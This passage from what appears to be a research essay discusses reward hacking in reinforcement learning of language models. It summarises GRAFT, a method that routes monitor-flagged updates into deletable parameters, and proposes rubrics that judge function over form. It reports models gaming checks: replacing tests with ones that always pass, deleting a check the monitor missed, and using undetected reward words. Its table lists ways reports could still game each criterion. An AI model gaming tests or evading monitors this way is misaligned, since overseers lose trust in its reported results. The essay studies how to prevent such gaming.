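Penalizing a detected hack may teach the policy a version that the detector misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead leave the reward unchanged and control which parameters training updates. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters to a frozen model. Attempts that a monitor flags update only the "forget" set, while other attempts update both. The developer deletes the forget set after training. Because the monitor never changes the reward, the policy earns no extra reward by evading the monitor.

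To keep the remaining parameters useful on their own, GRAFT also trains them separately, preferably on a task that offers no way to cheat.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and return code to test its own solution. The monitor detected cheating when the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but not when it removed the check that each number was used only once. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the check in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training and in almost none after the deletion. The share of problems it solved honestly also rose by about 16 percentage points.

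A smaller test more closely resembles gaming in prose. A model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions and earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor could detect "actually" but not "indeed". Penalizing the detected words taught the model to use undetected ones, in answers like "A banana is indeed yellow." Across six small tasks of this kind, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method tried, but the model often did worse at the task itself than it did with a penalty.

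The reinforcement-learning tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters, single-turn tasks and simple rule-based monitors. Another test trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, but by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and in a single run. None of the tests used research reports or a language-model monitor. GRAFT also needs some flagged examples. A variant in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* that doesn't use labelled hacks suppressed only about 63% of the hacking.

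A further difficulty is that a report can contain both a pointless table and a good explanation, whereas in the arithmetic task a hack replaces honest work. If a monitor flags the whole report, GRAFT sends everything learned from it to the forget set, and deleting that set could remove some of the model's skill at explaining. Ward and colleagues warn that useful skills can end up in the forget set even without this mixing of good and bad work.

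### Rewriting criteria from form to function

Some criteria concern only the form or wording of an answer. Yang and colleagues reproduce a rubric that requires the answer to a question about rolling a die to have at least four numbered sections with headings. Another rubric requires the answer to a question about a childhood elbow injury to include the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy can meet both requirements without helping readers understand the answer.

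The alternative is to state what the form should do for the reader. This table rewrites the data-centre criteria in that way.

| Original | New wording | What the judge needs | How a report could still game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison table | Compares forecasts for the same year, region and unit | The cited passages and a way to convert units | Compare forecasts that all copy one estimate |
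| Five or more sources | Supports each figure behind the conclusion with a source that states it | All of those sources | Base the conclusion on one figure that is easy to support |
| A quantified range | Gives a range with a probability and shows how it reached each end | The source figures and a repeat of the calculation | Choose assumptions that produce a convenient range |
| The main drivers named | Says how far each main driver could change the forecast | Evidence for each estimate | Discuss only drivers with published estimates |
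| An explanation of why forecasts differ | Identifies the assumption behind most of the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts | The methods of both forecasts and the expertise to compare them | Present a real but minor difference as the main one |

The rubric no longer requires a table or a fixed number of sources, so Report B could earn points for comparing forecasts in prose and for having two good sources.

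The new wording makes judging much more work, because a judge can mark the original criteria from the report alone but must check the cited sources to mark the new ones. If GRPO uses 16 reports per question and each cites 10 sources, one question could require up to 160 source checks. Storing the passages the agent has already read, as DR Tulu does, would avoid fetching them again.

The new criteria are also harder to mark consistently. Several contain more than one condition, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the judges' most common mistake was passing criteria that were only partly met. Splitting the criteria helps only partly. The explanation criterion would become three checks: the report names an assumption, the sources confirm that the forecasts differ on it, and the difference is large enough to explain most of the gap. The third is the hardest and most useful, but if the points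 are just added up, a report can earn the first two without meeting it. The checks would therefore need to be grouped in some way.

Wording can also become too elaborate. When a language model lengthened the criteria in ResearchRubrics, the judge agreed with people less often. It therefore seems sensible to use detailed wording only for what the reader most needs and to delete minor criteria, rather than rewrite them all.

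### Is every new criterion a new target?

One objection to rewriting the rubric is that each added criterion gives the policy something else to game. It also reduces the weight of the others. For example, adding a two-point item to the data-centre rubric reduces the explanation's share of the total from 30% to 25%. Adding an item that is easy to fake therefore makes the rubric worse.

However, a better rubric need not be much longer. In one of RubricArmor's tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 as accuracy improved, because most repairs changed existing criteria.

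Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to add missing criteria. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which the true reward would push the policy and $g_R$ the direction in which the rubric pushes it. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le C\,\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric and $C$ depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit on the error. But the result assumes that every listed criterion belongs in the true reward, with the right weight, and that the judge marks it correctly. "Five or more sources" fails the first assumption, and "explains why forecasts differ" fails the last if the judge accepts an empty sentence.

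So the objection is strongest against criteria that are easier to fake than to meet by doing the work. An extra requirement can help when it is hard to fake, as CaRR's connection check did by making search agents more accurate.

Criteria written against one particular trick are easier to game than criteria that state what the writing must do. Ward and colleagues' penalty stopped one way of cheating, but the model still cheated in another way. A penalty for redundant tables could likewise lead a model to write redundant bullet points, while a requirement that the comparison use the same year, region and unit would apply to both formats.
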